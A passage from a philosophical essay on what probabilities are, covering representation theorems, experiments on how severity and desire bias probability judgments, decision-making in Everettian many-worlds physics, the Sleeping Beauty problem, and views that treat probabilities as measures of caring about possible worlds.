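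That last consequence is hard to accept in the case of the election expert, who opposes a candidate so passionately that no payoff would matter to her if he won. If her bets were all there was to interpret, it would be neither true nor false that she expects him to win. But she tells her friends he will win, infers that his party will have to fill his old seat, and would be astonished if he lost.

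Many realists begin from facts like these. David Christensen argues that beliefs have important connections with emotions such as fear and anger as well as with preferences, so it is arbitrary to define them by their connection with preferences alone. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek imagine a Zen monk who has no preferences from which an interpreter could infer his beliefs, but who can still think rain more likely than snow. They conclude that we should treat degree of belief as a basic concept rather than define it by betting or preference.

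The monk is an extreme version of the election expert. He is indifferent about everything, whereas she is indifferent only about the states in which one candidate wins. His example would be less convincing to people who suspect that nobody could form or keep beliefs without any interests, but the expert's indifference is more ordinary and makes much the same point.

Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, attack how philosophers use representation theorems. They point out that a cash machine can be represented as a tireless bank teller, but it isn't one. Likewise, a theorem that represents an agent as maximising expected utility doesn't show that she does so. Suppose Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility, then acquires all of Moriarty's beliefs and values but somehow keeps his own old preferences. The theorem would assign him the same probabilities and utilities as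 before, and both would now be wrong. It can establish only that a possible agent with those probabilities and utilities would have Holmes's preferences.

An interpretivist will object that Holmes's new state of mind makes no sense, because beliefs and values that have no effect on preferences are hardly beliefs and values at all. That objection seems fair when the separation is complete, but ordinary people show partial separations. Meacham and Weisberg mention people who know that cockroaches are harmless but would still rather leave the room than brush one off the desk. Many of us would also drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer.

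We could defend expected utility by saying that people value a bargain more than the money, or that utility includes every impulse they act on. Utility would then be only the "residue of preference once belief is factored out", and the claim that people maximise it would be trivial. Meacham and Weisberg add that one could distort the notion of belief in the same way, by making it whatever remains of preference once we subtract desire. If we define each only as what remains after subtracting the other, nothing determines how to divide Anna's preferences between them.

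Part of the disagreement arises because one theorem is used for two purposes. In *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, Bradley distinguishes measuring degrees of belief and desire from justifying claims about what rational beliefs and desires are like. A bet can be a useful way to measure a belief even if it doesn't define the belief, much as a thermometer measures temperature without defining it. If so, Mr Smith's bets are a faulty measure of his beliefs, and we can ask how large the error is.

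For the problem of justification, Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, proposes to start with probability rather than with preferences, and to derive what an agent should prefer. The starting point is the kind of probability Joyce had defended. Joyce argued that degrees of belief should be probabilities because probabilities are closer to the truth, an argument that never mentions preferences. Suppose Anna's degrees of belief were 0.3 for a flood and 0.8 for a dry spring, where a truth counts as 1 and a falsehood as 0. Lowering each by 0.05 would make them add up to 1 and reduce the sum of the squared errors, from 1.13 to 1.125 if it floods and from 0.13 to 0.125 if it doesn't.

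Such an argument gives Anna a reason unrelated to money or gardens to have probabilities. It doesn't favour probabilities over numbers on Zynda's scale, because if truth counts as 10 and falsehood as 1, the most accurate numbers are those given by b = 9p + 1, as we should expect if his numbers are probabilities on another scale.

Interpretivists can also concede that an interpretation has to make sense of surprise, assertion and inference as well as preferences, and still keep their view. On such an interpretation, the expert expects the candidate to win. The two sides still disagree about whether her belief is an inner state that causes all this behaviour or a pattern in the behaviour itself, but on either view she has a belief that her bets don't show. Meacham and Weisberg mention a modest position that doesn't settle this in advance. It treats belief and desire as notions that began in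 everyday psychology, and leaves it to researchers to find out what they are and how they behave.

### Does a bad outcome seem more likely?

Psychologists have tested whether people keep probability and utility apart by changing how good or bad an event is and seeing whether people then give it a different probability. In one of the best-known experiments, reported in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, Elke Weber and Denis Hilton (1990) asked people what numbers they would attach to probability words in a doctor's statements about medical conditions. People gave the same word a higher number for common conditions than for rare ones. After Weber and Hilton allowed for this, people also gave it a higher number for more serious conditions. Serious conditions are usually rarer, so the two influences tend to pull in opposite directions and are hard to separate.

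In *Tactful or Doubtful?*, Jean-François Bonnefon and Gaëlle Villejoubert (2006) proposed that patients allow for politeness when they interpret a doctor's "possibly", which can express real doubt but can also soften bad news. They compared a doctor who says the patient will "possibly" become deaf with one who says the patient will "possibly" develop insomnia. People were more likely to hear the word as tact when the condition was deafness, and those who heard it as tact judged the condition more probable.

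If that is the explanation, severity affects the number even though the listener isn't confusing belief with value. The listener knows that people use gentler words when the news is worse, and corrects for it.

Because serious events are often rare, Adam Harris and Adam Corner (2011), in *Communicating Environmental Risks*, ran three studies about environmental hazards that varied how bad the event would be in ways designed to leave its background frequency unchanged. People again read the same expression as a higher probability when the event was more severe. Tact seems a less natural explanation here than when a doctor talks to a patient, but it's still possible, since officials may also try not to alarm people.

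In an earlier experiment, reported in *Estimating the Probability of Negative Events*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) showed people the chances in an unambiguous visual display instead of describing them in words. People still judged a controllable event more probable when it would be extremely bad than when it would be nearly neutral. The researchers explain this by the consequences of getting an estimate wrong. If you underestimate a serious danger, you may fail to prevent it, whereas if you overestimate it, you may only take some needless care.

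Suppose somebody thinks the true chance is 10%, 20% or 30%, each equally likely, and has to give a single figure. If the penalty for an error is proportional to its size and the same in either direction, 20% is the best answer. If the penalty is instead 3 for each point of underestimation and 1 for each point of overestimation, the expected penalty is 30 for an answer of 10%, about 13.3 for 20% and 10 for 30%. The person then answers 30%, with the same beliefs as before. The estimate somebody gives can therefore depend on the consequences of giving it as well as on what they believe.

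Research on wishful thinking looks for a shift in the other direction, towards what people want. In a classic design, participants guess whether the next card from a deck will be marked, when a marked card would win or lose them money. Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl's review *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (2007) found strong effects in experiments of this type but much less consistent support elsewhere. The five experiments in *The Desirability Bias in Predictions* (Windschitl and colleagues, 2010) supported the idea that people often judge the chances realistically, and lean towards the outcome they want only when they have to guess.

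In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (2024), Jan Engelmann and colleagues report five experiments in which 1,717 participants had to recognise visual patterns, some of which could bring an electric shock or a loss of money. People were less likely to identify these patterns correctly, especially when the picture was more ambiguous. The effect disappeared when the patterns concerned gains instead of losses. The researchers think people see what they hope to see in order to reduce their anxiety.

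Even a shift like this need not be a simple failure to separate belief from desire. In *Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking Are Compatible*, David Melnikoff and Nina Strohminger (2024) propose that adopting a goal gives people new feelings about the possible outcomes, which they treat as evidence. Two people with the same prior and opposite goals could then reach opposite conclusions from the same facts, even though both updated by Bayes' theorem.

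None of these results suggests that probability and utility are a single quantity. People easily tell a small chance of deafness from a larger chance of insomnia, even when the product of probability and utility is the same for both. They could not do this if they kept track only of the product. The card experiments are the best evidence that people keep track of probability separately, because a wish can change what people guess while their estimate of the chances stays close to the composition of the deck.

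Two quantities can also be distinct while influencing each other. The draft on realism treats belief and utility as independent, meaning that any possible belief could go with any possible utility. This can be true even if fear makes some combinations more common than others. It would be false only if a person's desires determined her beliefs, and no experiment on wishful thinking has found anything like that.

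The influence matters to anyone who relies on an expert. Mr Smith is judging an ambiguous case, his wife's operation, and he dreads one of the outcomes. Engelmann and colleagues found the strongest effects under these conditions. Even if his wife could remove the value of money from his bets entirely and learn that he gives her an even chance, hope could still have raised his estimate.

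## Branching universes: chances of outcomes or concern for successors

In all the cases so far, only one of the possible states is actual, and the agent doesn't know which. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a measurement occurs. Someone who believes this still has to decide how to bet on measurements, but the numbers that guide her bets can hardly measure her doubt about what will happen. They might instead measure how much she cares about the people who will experience each outcome.

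Quantum mechanics describes a particle by a state that can combine several possibilities, each with a number called an *amplitude*. Someone who measures the particle sees a single result, and by the *Born rule*, its probability is the squared size of its amplitude. In 1957 the physicist Hugh Everett proposed that all the possible results occur. Wallace (2026) explains in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse* how the equations that let a particle be in a combination of two states also put anyone who looks at it into a combination of two states, one in which she sees the first result and one in which she sees the second. Contact with the surroundings soon stops the two parts from affecting each other, a process called *decoherence*, and each part then develops like an ordinary world. These worlds are called *branches*, and a branch's *weight* is the squared size of its amplitude.

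Suppose Lena is about to measure a particle that can be "up" or "down", with amplitudes of about 0.949 and 0.316. The weights are then 0.9 and 0.1. She can accept a bet that wins her £20 if the result is up and loses her £100 if it is down.

### What is left to be uncertain about?

If there is only one world, Lena doesn't know whether she will win. If Everett is right and she knows the particle's state, she knows that both results will occur. Each outcome "will be observed with probability 1, albeit in different worlds" (*Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, 2026).

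The philosopher Simon Saunders argued in 1998 that she should still wonder which result she will see. In his view, she can't expect to see nothing, because having two successors is not death, and she can't expect to see both results at once, because nobody will. So she must expect to see one of them, without knowing which.

Greaves (2003) rejects this argument in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*. She and Saunders agree that a later person is Lena if the right physical and psychological connections link them, with no further fact needed. Those connections link Lena to both of her successors, so she will see up and she will see down, although no one will see both. In Greaves's view, people can be uncertain only about a fact they don't know, and there is no fact about which single successor Lena will become.

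Greaves proposes that the numbers in Lena's decisions measure how much Lena cares about each branch. Greaves follows Derek Parfit, who held that what matters in survival is the existence of future people with the right connections to oneself. On that view, Lena has the same reason to care about both successors that anyone has to care about one. She still has to weigh their interests against each other, and her *caring measure* gives the weights.

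| | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|
| Branch weight | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Gain or loss | £20 | −£100 |
| If there is one world | Lena probably wins | Lena probably doesn't lose |
| If there are many | a successor certainly wins and counts for 0.9 | a successor certainly loses and counts for 0.1 |
| Product | 18 | −10 |

The bet is worth 8 on either reading, so Lena accepts. When an observer rescaled Anna's bets on the river, the probabilities still had to add up to 1. Here both branches are certain, so the difference between 0.9 and 0.1 reflects only how much Lena cares about each branch.

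Lena's bets now depend on two kinds of value: how much she cares about a successor and what a pound is worth to that successor. She would make the same bets if she cared equally about both successors but a pound were worth 1.8 after up and 0.2 after down. Something other than her bets must therefore fix her degrees of care at 0.9 and 0.1. The physics could do so if a rational agent had to care about branches in proportion to their weights.

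### The Deutsch-Wallace argument

In 1999 the physicist David Deutsch argued that rationality does require this, and Wallace developed the argument. They start from axioms like Savage's, applied to branches instead of states. They add that an agent should be indifferent between two descriptions of the same physical situation, and that she shouldn't care how an instrument measures a quantity, as long as it does. Wallace calls the second requirement *measurement neutrality*.

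The argument starts with the case of equal amplitudes. Wallace (2005) gives a simple version in *Three kinds of branching universe*, an unpublished paper that he warns readers he may no longer endorse. Lena can bet on up or on down, for the same prize. As soon as a machine has paid out any winnings, it erases every trace of the result and of which bet she made. Either bet leaves one branch in which she has the prize and one in which she doesn't, so the two bets lead to physically identical futures. If she cares only about having the money later, she must be indifferent between the bets, so the two branches count equally. Because she doesn't mind the erasure, they also count equally without it.

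The erasure removes anything that could make a pound worth more after one result than after the other. But Lena is indifferent to the erasure only if the result didn't already affect the value of her money. So the argument still depends on an assumption like Savage's, that the prize is worth the same in every state.

For the weights 0.9 and 0.1, suppose Lena links the particle to a second system with ten possible readings, so that up goes with readings 1 to 9 and down with reading 10. The amplitude of up is spread evenly over nine readings. Each has an amplitude of 0.949/3, or 0.316, because the nine squares must add up to 0.9. Reading 10 also has an amplitude of 0.316, so all ten readings count equally, at 0.1 each. Up includes nine of them, so it counts for 0.9. By measurement neutrality, it must also count for 0.9 when Lena measures the particle directly.

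Greaves thinks her own reading weakens this last step. If Lena were uncertain which result she would see, the workings of the instrument would seem irrelevant. But if she cares about her successors, she may also care how many there are. Suppose she cares equally about each. If the direct measurement gives her two successors, the bet is worth 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 100 = −40 and she declines. If the roundabout measurement gives her ten, nine of whom win, the bet is worth 8 and she accepts. Anyone who tells her that the method of measurement can't matter is simply assuming that she is wrong.

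Greaves rejects equal concern for a different reason: nobody can count the branches. According to Wallace, a description that contains 100 branches on one scale may contain 10,000 on a finer one, and even the ratios between the numbers of branches may change. Total weight doesn't have this problem. *The Born Rule as the Unique Refinement-Stable Induced Weight* (2026) proves that, under stated conditions, squared amplitudes are the only weights that remain stable when the description becomes finer. According to the paper, the theorem is not about how agents should divide their credence, so it leaves open whether Lena should use the weights as probabilities, as degrees of concern, or not at all.

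Greaves therefore accepts the Born rule as more or less a basic principle of rationality, supported by the lack of any systematic alternative. She compares it with self-interest. If a future person is me only because of physical and psychological connections, someone could ask why those connections give me a reason to look after that person, and there may be no further answer. On this view, the Deutsch-Wallace proof shows that the Born rule fits well with other principles, but it wouldn't persuade someone who rejected the rule.

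Richard Dawid and Karim Thébault object that Deutsch and Wallace's argument is circular. The argument assumes separate branches, but decoherence leaves tiny terms that connect them. We can ignore those terms only if we already take a small amplitude to mean a small probability. *Incoherent?* (2025) replies that we can establish the existence of branches without using probabilities. If so, Deutsch and Wallace can assume branches, but they still need measurement neutrality.

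### Why should a low weight make someone matter less?

In *Probability in the Everett World*, Huw Price, a critic of this approach, imagines a "Heretic" who takes her weights from a different quantum state. Two results have equal amplitudes, but she gives them weights of 1/3 and 2/3. She prefers to bet on the second result even if a machine will erase the record, because she thinks she is twice as likely to win. This defence depends on treating the weights as probabilities. If they measure concern, she prefers one of two physically identical futures because of what happened for a moment before the erasure, which is consistent but a strange thing to care about.

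Price makes a stronger objection in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2008). He imagines that a shark has bitten off his right leg. A clinic offers to make a reversed copy of his left leg and attach it, and he accepts a small risk that the operation will leave him with no legs. He then learns that the clinic will really copy his whole body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up with no legs. This makes the operation much less attractive. Learning that the copy was in another branch with a very low weight wouldn't make it more attractive.

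Price argues that when we take an ordinary risk, we can largely ignore the unlucky person we might become because he probably won't exist. In a branching universe he certainly will, so Lena's bet takes £100 from a real person, and she needs a reason other than low probability to discount his loss.

David Papineau argued in 1996 that Everettians are no worse off than anyone else, because nobody can explain why we should act on known chances even in a single world. Price replies that probabilities are like a map that people draw to guide decisions under uncertainty. He sees no mystery in why someone who accepts the map uses it that way, but he says there must first be some uncertainty to map.

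He also doubts that Lena should add up her successors' gains and losses. Suppose a parent can leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. Nobody is worse off under the second will, but many people would think it worse because it is unfair. Lena might likewise refuse to harm one successor to give another a modest gain. An observer who thought there was only one world would think she was very averse to risk.

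Greaves answers that Lena's successors are all Lena, whereas the children are different people. Price objects that decision theory doesn't require an agent to benefit from her own choices. People on their deathbeds make sensible decisions about a future they won't see. Greaves's answer has some merit, since we accept pain that is certain at the dentist's today for our own comfort next year. But that supports only adding up gains and losses, because nobody thinks the pain at the dentist's counts for a tenth on the grounds that it has a low weight.

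Although branches can't be counted, part of Price's idea doesn't require counting them. Lena could treat the two *outcomes* as equally deserving of her concern without assigning numbers to them or asking how many branches contain each. Price admits that this falls well short of a complete policy for making decisions. But it suggests that rationality alone doesn't require Lena to care by weight, even if caring by weight is the most workable policy anyone has proposed.

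### Can results confirm the theory?

Physicists believe quantum mechanics because observed frequencies match its probabilities. Suppose Lena doesn't know whether the particles a machine produces have a weight of 0.9 or 0.5 for up. She measures ten and finds nine up. In a single world, the probability of nine ups is 10 × 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.39, if the weight is 0.9, and 10 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.01, if it is 0.5. The result favours 0.9 by a factor of about 40.

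In a branching universe, all 1,024 possible sequences of ten results occur under either hypothesis. Lena was certain in advance that somebody would see nine ups. So frequencies, which helped us tell the two doctors apart, seem to have no value as evidence here.

A caring measure doesn't obviously restore it. A mother who cares more about her son in Leeds than about her daughter in York has no reason to think an unsigned letter is more likely to come from Leeds. Similarly, even if Lena should have cared 40 times as much about the successors who see nine ups on one hypothesis as on the other, it isn't clear why seeing nine ups should change her opinion of the hypotheses.

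Greaves's first reply is that Lena's caring measure fixes the prices at which she will bet on the results. If she then revises her opinion of the hypotheses other than by conditionalisation, a bookmaker can offer her a series of bets that leaves her with a loss in every branch. Greaves admits that this argument doesn't work against someone who treats the results as irrelevant and doesn't revise her opinion at all.

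Price thinks an Everettian may have to be that person, at least when she compares hypotheses about the weights. If she considers all the evidence, including the results she knows occurred in other branches, it is the same on every hypothesis. But when she compares Everett's theory with a single-world theory, every result would seem to support Everett's, because it implies that every possible result will certainly occur somewhere. Greaves regards this as absurd and concludes that this way of revising one's opinions must be wrong, while Price suspects that the fault lies with Everett's theory.

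*Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) takes an intermediate position. It accepts that we need weights to say what a typical observer should expect, since otherwise every oddity would too easily count as evidence for Everett. But it argues that weights may not settle every question about evidence, such as why there are any living observers at all.

In 2010 Greaves and Wayne Myrvold gave a more general reply. According to Saunders's *Chance in the Everett interpretation* (2016), they extended the Bayesian theory of confirmation to treat branching and non-branching theories alike. Weights then play the role that chances play in ordinary confirmation, and Lena's result again favours the first hypothesis by a factor of 40. Saunders adds that any remaining difficulty applies to every theory of chance. Even in a single world, Lena could see a freakish run of results and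 draw the wrong conclusion.

A freakish run of outcomes probably won't happen in a single world, but it certainly happens somewhere in a branching universe. If up has a weight of 0.9 for each of ten particles, the branch in which all ten are down has a weight of one in ten billion, and its inhabitants will be badly misled. *Against Many Worlds* (2026) argues that we can't dismiss such branches as improbable while we are still trying to show that weights are probabilities.

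Adrian Kent makes a related point in *One world versus many* (2009). He imagines universes whose branches have weights that do nothing, to show that having weights isn't enough. A reason to care about branches in proportion to their weight isn't enough either, because caring doesn't explain why we see what we see. In his view, the most sympathetic way to rescue Greaves and Myrvold's account is to suppose that the universe contains copies of each branch in proportion to its weight. There would then be nine copies of Lena seeing up for every one seeing down, and she could regard herself as a typical copy. But quantum mechanics doesn't include these copies.

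Even a probability of being in one branch rather than another might not let Lena learn about the machine from her results. Emily Adlam's *The Problem of Confirmation in the Everett Interpretation* (2015) sets out an argument that an Everettian who sees a result learns only where she is in the universe. Some philosophers hold that learning where you are should never change your opinion about what the universe as a whole is like. If they are right, Lena learns only that she is in a branch with nine ups. That principle is disputed, and Greaves and Myrvold's supporters have good reason to reject it, because if it were true, experiments could not support any branching theory.

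### Not knowing which branch one is in

Sebens and Carroll look for the missing uncertainty in the moments after the measurement. If Lena is blindfolded, the universe branches before either of her successors sees the result. Each can then know everything about the universe as a whole and still not know which branch she is in. Sebens and Carroll (2014) argue in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* that each successor's degrees of belief at that point should equal the branch weights.

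Their main principle is that changes elsewhere shouldn't affect the probabilities of results on an instrument. Suppose two results have equal amplitudes. One screen shows a heart or a diamond, and another shows a club or a spade. At first the heart goes with the club and the diamond with the spade. Somebody then rewires the second screen so that the heart goes with the spade. This shouldn't change the probability of a heart. By the same reasoning, the probability of a spade should depend only on the second screen, so it is also the same in both arrangements. After the rewiring, the heart and the spade are in the same branch and must be equally probable. They were therefore equally probable before, when they were in different branches, so each branch has a probability of 1/2.

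Unequal weights must again be divided into equal parts. *The Quantum Measurement Problem* (2025), a review, notes that the derivation is strictly valid only when the ratios of amplitudes are square roots of rational numbers. Lena's ratio is 3, the square root of 9, so the derivation covers her case, and the probability of up is 0.9.

This makes 0.9 a degree of belief, but only after the branching, and Lena has to decide about her bet before it. Sebens and Carroll accept that she has nothing to be uncertain about before the branching, but think that rules for her decision can still be derived. One way is to use Wallace's principle, which Greaves accepts, that if Lena will rationally adopt a strategy later without learning anything relevant in between, she should adopt it now. But Greaves thinks this obscures the real reason Lena accepts the bet, which is that she cares more about the successor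 who wins, not that both successors will be briefly unsure where they are.

Other recent work postulates the probabilities. *Does Probability Require a Single History?* (2026) adds a law that the weights are objective probabilities for the record a future observer will find in her own branch, even though every record exists. *The Future-Record Model of Everettian Probability* (2026) extends this to physical records that no observer survives to read, so a result that kills the experimenter keeps its weight. Under such a law, 0.9 would be a chance before Lena looks. Greaves would presumably ask what it was a chance of, since Lena will not get one record rather than the other.

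The two readings could lead to different choices if Lena cared about fairness between her successors. Before the measurement, she might refuse the bet because one of them would certainly lose £100. If her blindfolded successors were offered the same bet after the measurement, each could reason that she had a 0.9 probability of having won, and accept for her own sake. The one in the down branch would then suffer the loss that Lena had refused to impose. Wallace's principle forbids this change of mind, but Price's examples make it understandable. If Lena cared about her successors in proportion to their weights, she would accept both times, and nobody could tell from her bets when uncertainty had replaced concern.

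## Sleeping Beauty and the weighting of possible worlds

Lena's blindfolded successors don't know which branch they are in. Memory loss can put someone in a similar position without any branching. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga published in 2000, researchers put Beauty to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after a drug has made her forget Monday. Beauty knows the plan, but every waking feels the same to her. When she wakes, what probability should she give to heads?

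*Sleeping Kelly* (Abramowitz, 2025) quotes Elga's short arguments for the two usual answers. *Halfers* say 1/2, because Beauty knew on Sunday that the coin was fair and that the researchers would wake her, so waking tells her nothing new. *Thirders* say 1/3, because a hundred runs of the experiment would produce about 50 wakings after heads and 100 after tails. Neither side disputes the other's arithmetic. If Beauty always guesses heads, she will be right in half of the experiments but at only a third of her wakings.

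### Money, chocolate and planets

David Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, tries to find the answer by asking how Beauty should bet. At each waking, he offers her a bet that wins $2 if the coin landed heads and loses $1 if it landed tails. She bets once and wins $2 after heads, but bets twice and loses $2 in total after tails. She breaks even on average, and a bet at these odds normally breaks even when the chance of winning is 1/3.

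This works because money from different wakings adds up, but pleasures may not. Suppose that at each waking Beauty can choose between a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads and a piece of chocolate if a random number between 0 and 1 falls below p. The p that makes her indifferent is supposed to be her probability for heads. Suppose also that she thinks eating the chocolate twice, and forgetting it both times, is no better than eating it once. If she bets on heads, she has the pleasure with a probability of 1/2. If she bets on the random number, she has one try after heads and two after tails, and the probability that at least one of two tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)², or 2p − p². She is indifferent when

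½p + ½(2p − p²) = ½, which simplifies to 3p − p² = 1,

so p = (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382. If the second chocolate is as good as the first, the p² drops out and p is 1/3. Matolcsi himself thinks the second chocolate adds something, but less than the first, so his answer lies between the two.

Nobody defends 0.382 as the probability of heads. The figure also depends on Beauty getting a new random number at each waking. If the researchers draw one number and use it for both wakings, she has no second try, and the results change.

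| Value of the second chocolate | p with a new number each time | p with one number for both wakings |
|---|---|---|
| As good as the first | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Half as good | 0.354 | 0.400 |
| Worth nothing | 0.382 | 0.500 |

Beauty knows the same things about the coin in every row, so the differences between the rows come from how she values a repeated experience. A thirder can explain the 0.382 and still hold that the probability of heads is 1/3. If both wakings after tails bring a chocolate and the pleasure counts only once, the thirder can credit each waking with half of it. A chocolate won with the random number is then worth 1 after heads but 1 − p/2, or 0.81, on average after tails. On this account, the bet combines a probability of 1/3 with a prize whose value varies with the state, as Mr Smith's bets did.

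Matolcsi points out that money has the same fault, since ten dollars buys very little in a hyperinflation. He therefore looks for a prize that keeps its value, and suggests a happy planet that appears so far away that nothing on Earth affects it. If two such planets are twice as good as one, Beauty's answer is 1/3 again. The planet serves as one of Savage's constant prizes, but it fails for larger questions. If someone bets on whether we live in a computer simulation, it is unclear whether the planet should appear inside the simulation or outside it. If the bet is on how many alien civilisations there are, one more happy planet may matter less when there are already many. Matolcsi keeps probabilities for ordinary questions, such as whether it will rain, but for questions like Beauty's he asks which bet we have in mind.

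### Armstrong's decisions without probabilities

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, argues that probability is the wrong tool for such problems and that we can find the right decision without it. Halfers and thirders agree that the coin is fair and that Beauty will make the same choice whenever she wakes. Armstrong's theory uses only these two points and her utility function. On Sunday she can work out which choice she wants to make on waking and commit to it.

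To work this out, she must know how she values the people who will wake. Armstrong treats the Monday and Tuesday Beauties as two agents, because after the drug it is not obvious that one would give up a chocolate so that the other could have three. It is even less obvious in a variant with no sleeper, where the coin toss determines whether one person or two are created.

Suppose wellbeing rises evenly with money. A Beauty who wants the greatest total wellbeing will risk $1 at each waking only if heads brings at least $2, because tails costs $2 in total. A Beauty who cares about the average wellbeing of the Beauties who wake will accept $1, because tails costs each of them only $1. The first bets like a thirder and the second like a halfer, though both gave heads a probability of 1/2 on Sunday. What a selfish Beauty should do depends on who counts as herself, and Armstrong distinguishes two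 versions of selfishness that lead to different decisions.

Beauty's choices can also be ambiguous because she may or may not take responsibility for what she does at the other waking. A thirder who counts only what her present choice causes will value the $2 bet at 1/3 × 2 − 2/3 × 1 = 0. A halfer who treats her choice as evidence of her choice at the other waking, as an agent in Jeffrey's theory would, expects to lose $2 after tails, so she values it at 1/2 × 2 − 1/2 × 2 = 0. Armstrong notes that these two agents generally reach the same decisions. The thirder considers tails more probable, while the halfer thinks more is at stake if the coin landed tails.

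Abramowitz objects to adding up expected payoffs because somebody who stakes everything whenever the expected payoff is positive will eventually go bankrupt. He asks what fraction b of her wealth Beauty should bet on tails, at even odds, to make it grow as fast as possible over many experiments. The answer is a third, which maximises log(1 − b) + 2 log(1 + b). She reaches the same answer whether she gives tails a probability of 1/2 and accounts for betting twice if the coin lands tails, or gives tails 2/3 and considers one waking at a time.

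He nevertheless argues that a bookmaker can exploit halfers. Suppose Beauty has £100 on Sunday and accepts a bet that doubles her money if the coin lands tails and takes just over a third of it if it lands heads. Each time she wakes, she accepts another bet that adds half to her money if the coin landed heads and takes just under a third of it if it landed tails. She ends with slightly less than £100 after heads and about £89 after tails. Each bet looks good to a halfer who considers it alone, but a halfer who remembers that tails means losing a third twice will refuse the bet offered on waking. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) observes that arguments of this kind generally favour thirders, but halfers may be able to resist them, particularly if they treat their choices as evidence.

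Some authors still argue about the probability without mentioning bets. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) imagines a visitor, Prince Probability, who arrives at the laboratory at a random moment in the 48 hours and finds Beauty awake. If she is awake for ten hours each time, he will find her awake with probability 10/48 after heads and 20/48 after tails. Finding her awake should therefore lower his probability for heads to 1/3, and finding her asleep should raise it to about 0.58. The paper holds that Beauty gets the same evidence from being awake as the Prince gets from finding her awake. A halfer can reply that the Prince might have found her asleep, whereas Beauty knew that the researchers would question her only when she was awake. This disagreement does not depend on the value of a forgotten chocolate, and it remains substantive even though Armstrong and Matolcsi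 show that Beauty can decide how to bet without settling it.

### Caring about possible worlds

Armstrong's Beauty still has an ordinary probability for the coin. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Wei Dai (2009) considers replacing that probability too. He lists four things the weights we give to possible worlds might mean. The first is that only one world is real, and the weights are our beliefs about which one. The second is that all of them are real, and the weights are our beliefs about which one we are in. The third is that some worlds are more real than others, and the weights measure how real each is. The fourth is that all of them are real, and the weights measure how much we care about each. The starting weights seem arbitrary on every reading, because we have no reason to favour one world over another before we have observed anything. Dai leans towards the fourth reading because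 people are allowed to have arbitrary values.

Scott Garrabrant extended this idea to all mathematically possible worlds. Greaves could take her caring measure from the physics of branching, but Garrabrant thinks no fact about the worlds determines the weights. Giving a world more weight doesn't mean wishing it were real, just as Anna's having little at stake in a flood doesn't mean she wishes for or against one. Someone who cares only about worlds with a god need not be pleased that there is one. She acts as if there is a god because nothing she could achieve in the other worlds matters to her.

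Garrabrant keeps ordinary probabilities for logical and mathematical questions. Few people know the 10,000th digit of pi, but it is the same in every world, so there are no worlds with different digits to divide one's care between. This boundary is less clear than it looks, because most people would pay a penny to save their families if some distant digit of pi turns out to be even, and another penny to save them if it turns out to be odd, although one of the two cases is impossible. If people can care about a case that doesn't exist, the caring view could cover mathematics too. But if ordinary probability can handle such cases, it is less clear why worlds need a different account.

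### Can anyone be mistaken?

Even if probabilities express what we care about, Garrabrant can say that a person who thinks a biased coin is fair has a false belief, not just unusual tastes. He distinguishes *terminal* beliefs, which a person doesn't derive from anything else, from *instrumental* beliefs, which she holds because she thinks they follow from terminal ones. Suppose she cares most about worlds with simple regularities, and infers that this coin will behave like the coins she has seen before. If she has forgotten that Garrabrant chose the coin for a thought experiment, her inference is mistaken, and so is her instrumental belief that the coin is fair, though her preference for simple regularities can't be mistaken in this way.

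One of Dai's readers asked whether a creationist and an atheist would then differ only in taste, and why he shouldn't put all the weight on worlds where everything turns out as he wishes. Dai answered that choosing the starting weights would become a question for moral philosophy, but that people can't choose what to care about just because it is convenient. He doubted the reader would start buying lottery tickets if someone proved that all possible worlds were real. The reader replied that wishing had never worked for him, which was evidence that he lived in a world where it doesn't. But his past experience is evidence about the future only if he already gives more weight to worlds where the future resembles the past.

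The commenter kokotajlod raised a harder problem under *I like simplicity, but not THAT much* (Benya, 2014). Someone who believes a teapot orbits between Mars and Jupiter could defend the belief by caring only about the copies of himself who live in solar systems with such a teapot. Garrabrant conceded that there is no objective difference between this defence and his own, though from his point of view simple worlds really do matter more. Kokotajlod also imagined two groups of physicists who expect different results from a new collider because they measure simplicity differently. On the caring view, the experiment couldn't show either group to be wrong, because the group whose prediction failed could say it had turned out to be in a world it cared less about.

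The losers would still change their plans, because their later actions could help only worlds in which the collider gave that result. The caring view can therefore explain why people respond to experiments, but not why a failed prediction counts against the weights that led to it. That is a considerable weakness in a theory of belief.

Kokotajlod proposed a test of whether such weights are values. Suppose Garrabrant cares four times as much about a simple world as about a complicated one, and then learns that the simple world is objectively four times as real. If his weights were an ordinary preference, he should now give the simple world sixteen times the weight of the complicated one. Garrabrant said he would not multiply the two sets of weights, because the objective ones would replace his own. His weights therefore behave more like a provisional estimate than a taste, though he compares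 them to a moral code that someone believes is subjective and later finds to be objective.

### Why favour simple worlds?

Garrabrant's rule gives a world less weight the longer its description is, which is similar to the rule that caused trouble with Pascal's mugger. This seems unfair to people who live in complicated worlds, and kokotajlod called it "physics racism". Garrabrant replied that there are infinitely many worlds, so no one can give each an equal share of a finite total, and that his rule is the closest he can get to treating them equally.

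To see why, suppose we write each world's laws as a program at the start of an endless string of 0s and 1s, and the computer ignores everything after the program. We give half our care to the strings that begin with 0 and half to those that begin with 1, and keep dividing it equally at each later digit. One string in 1,024 begins with a given ten-digit program, but only about one in a million begins with a given twenty-digit program. Simple worlds, which have shorter programs, get more weight because a larger share of the strings describes them, although we have treated all strings alike.

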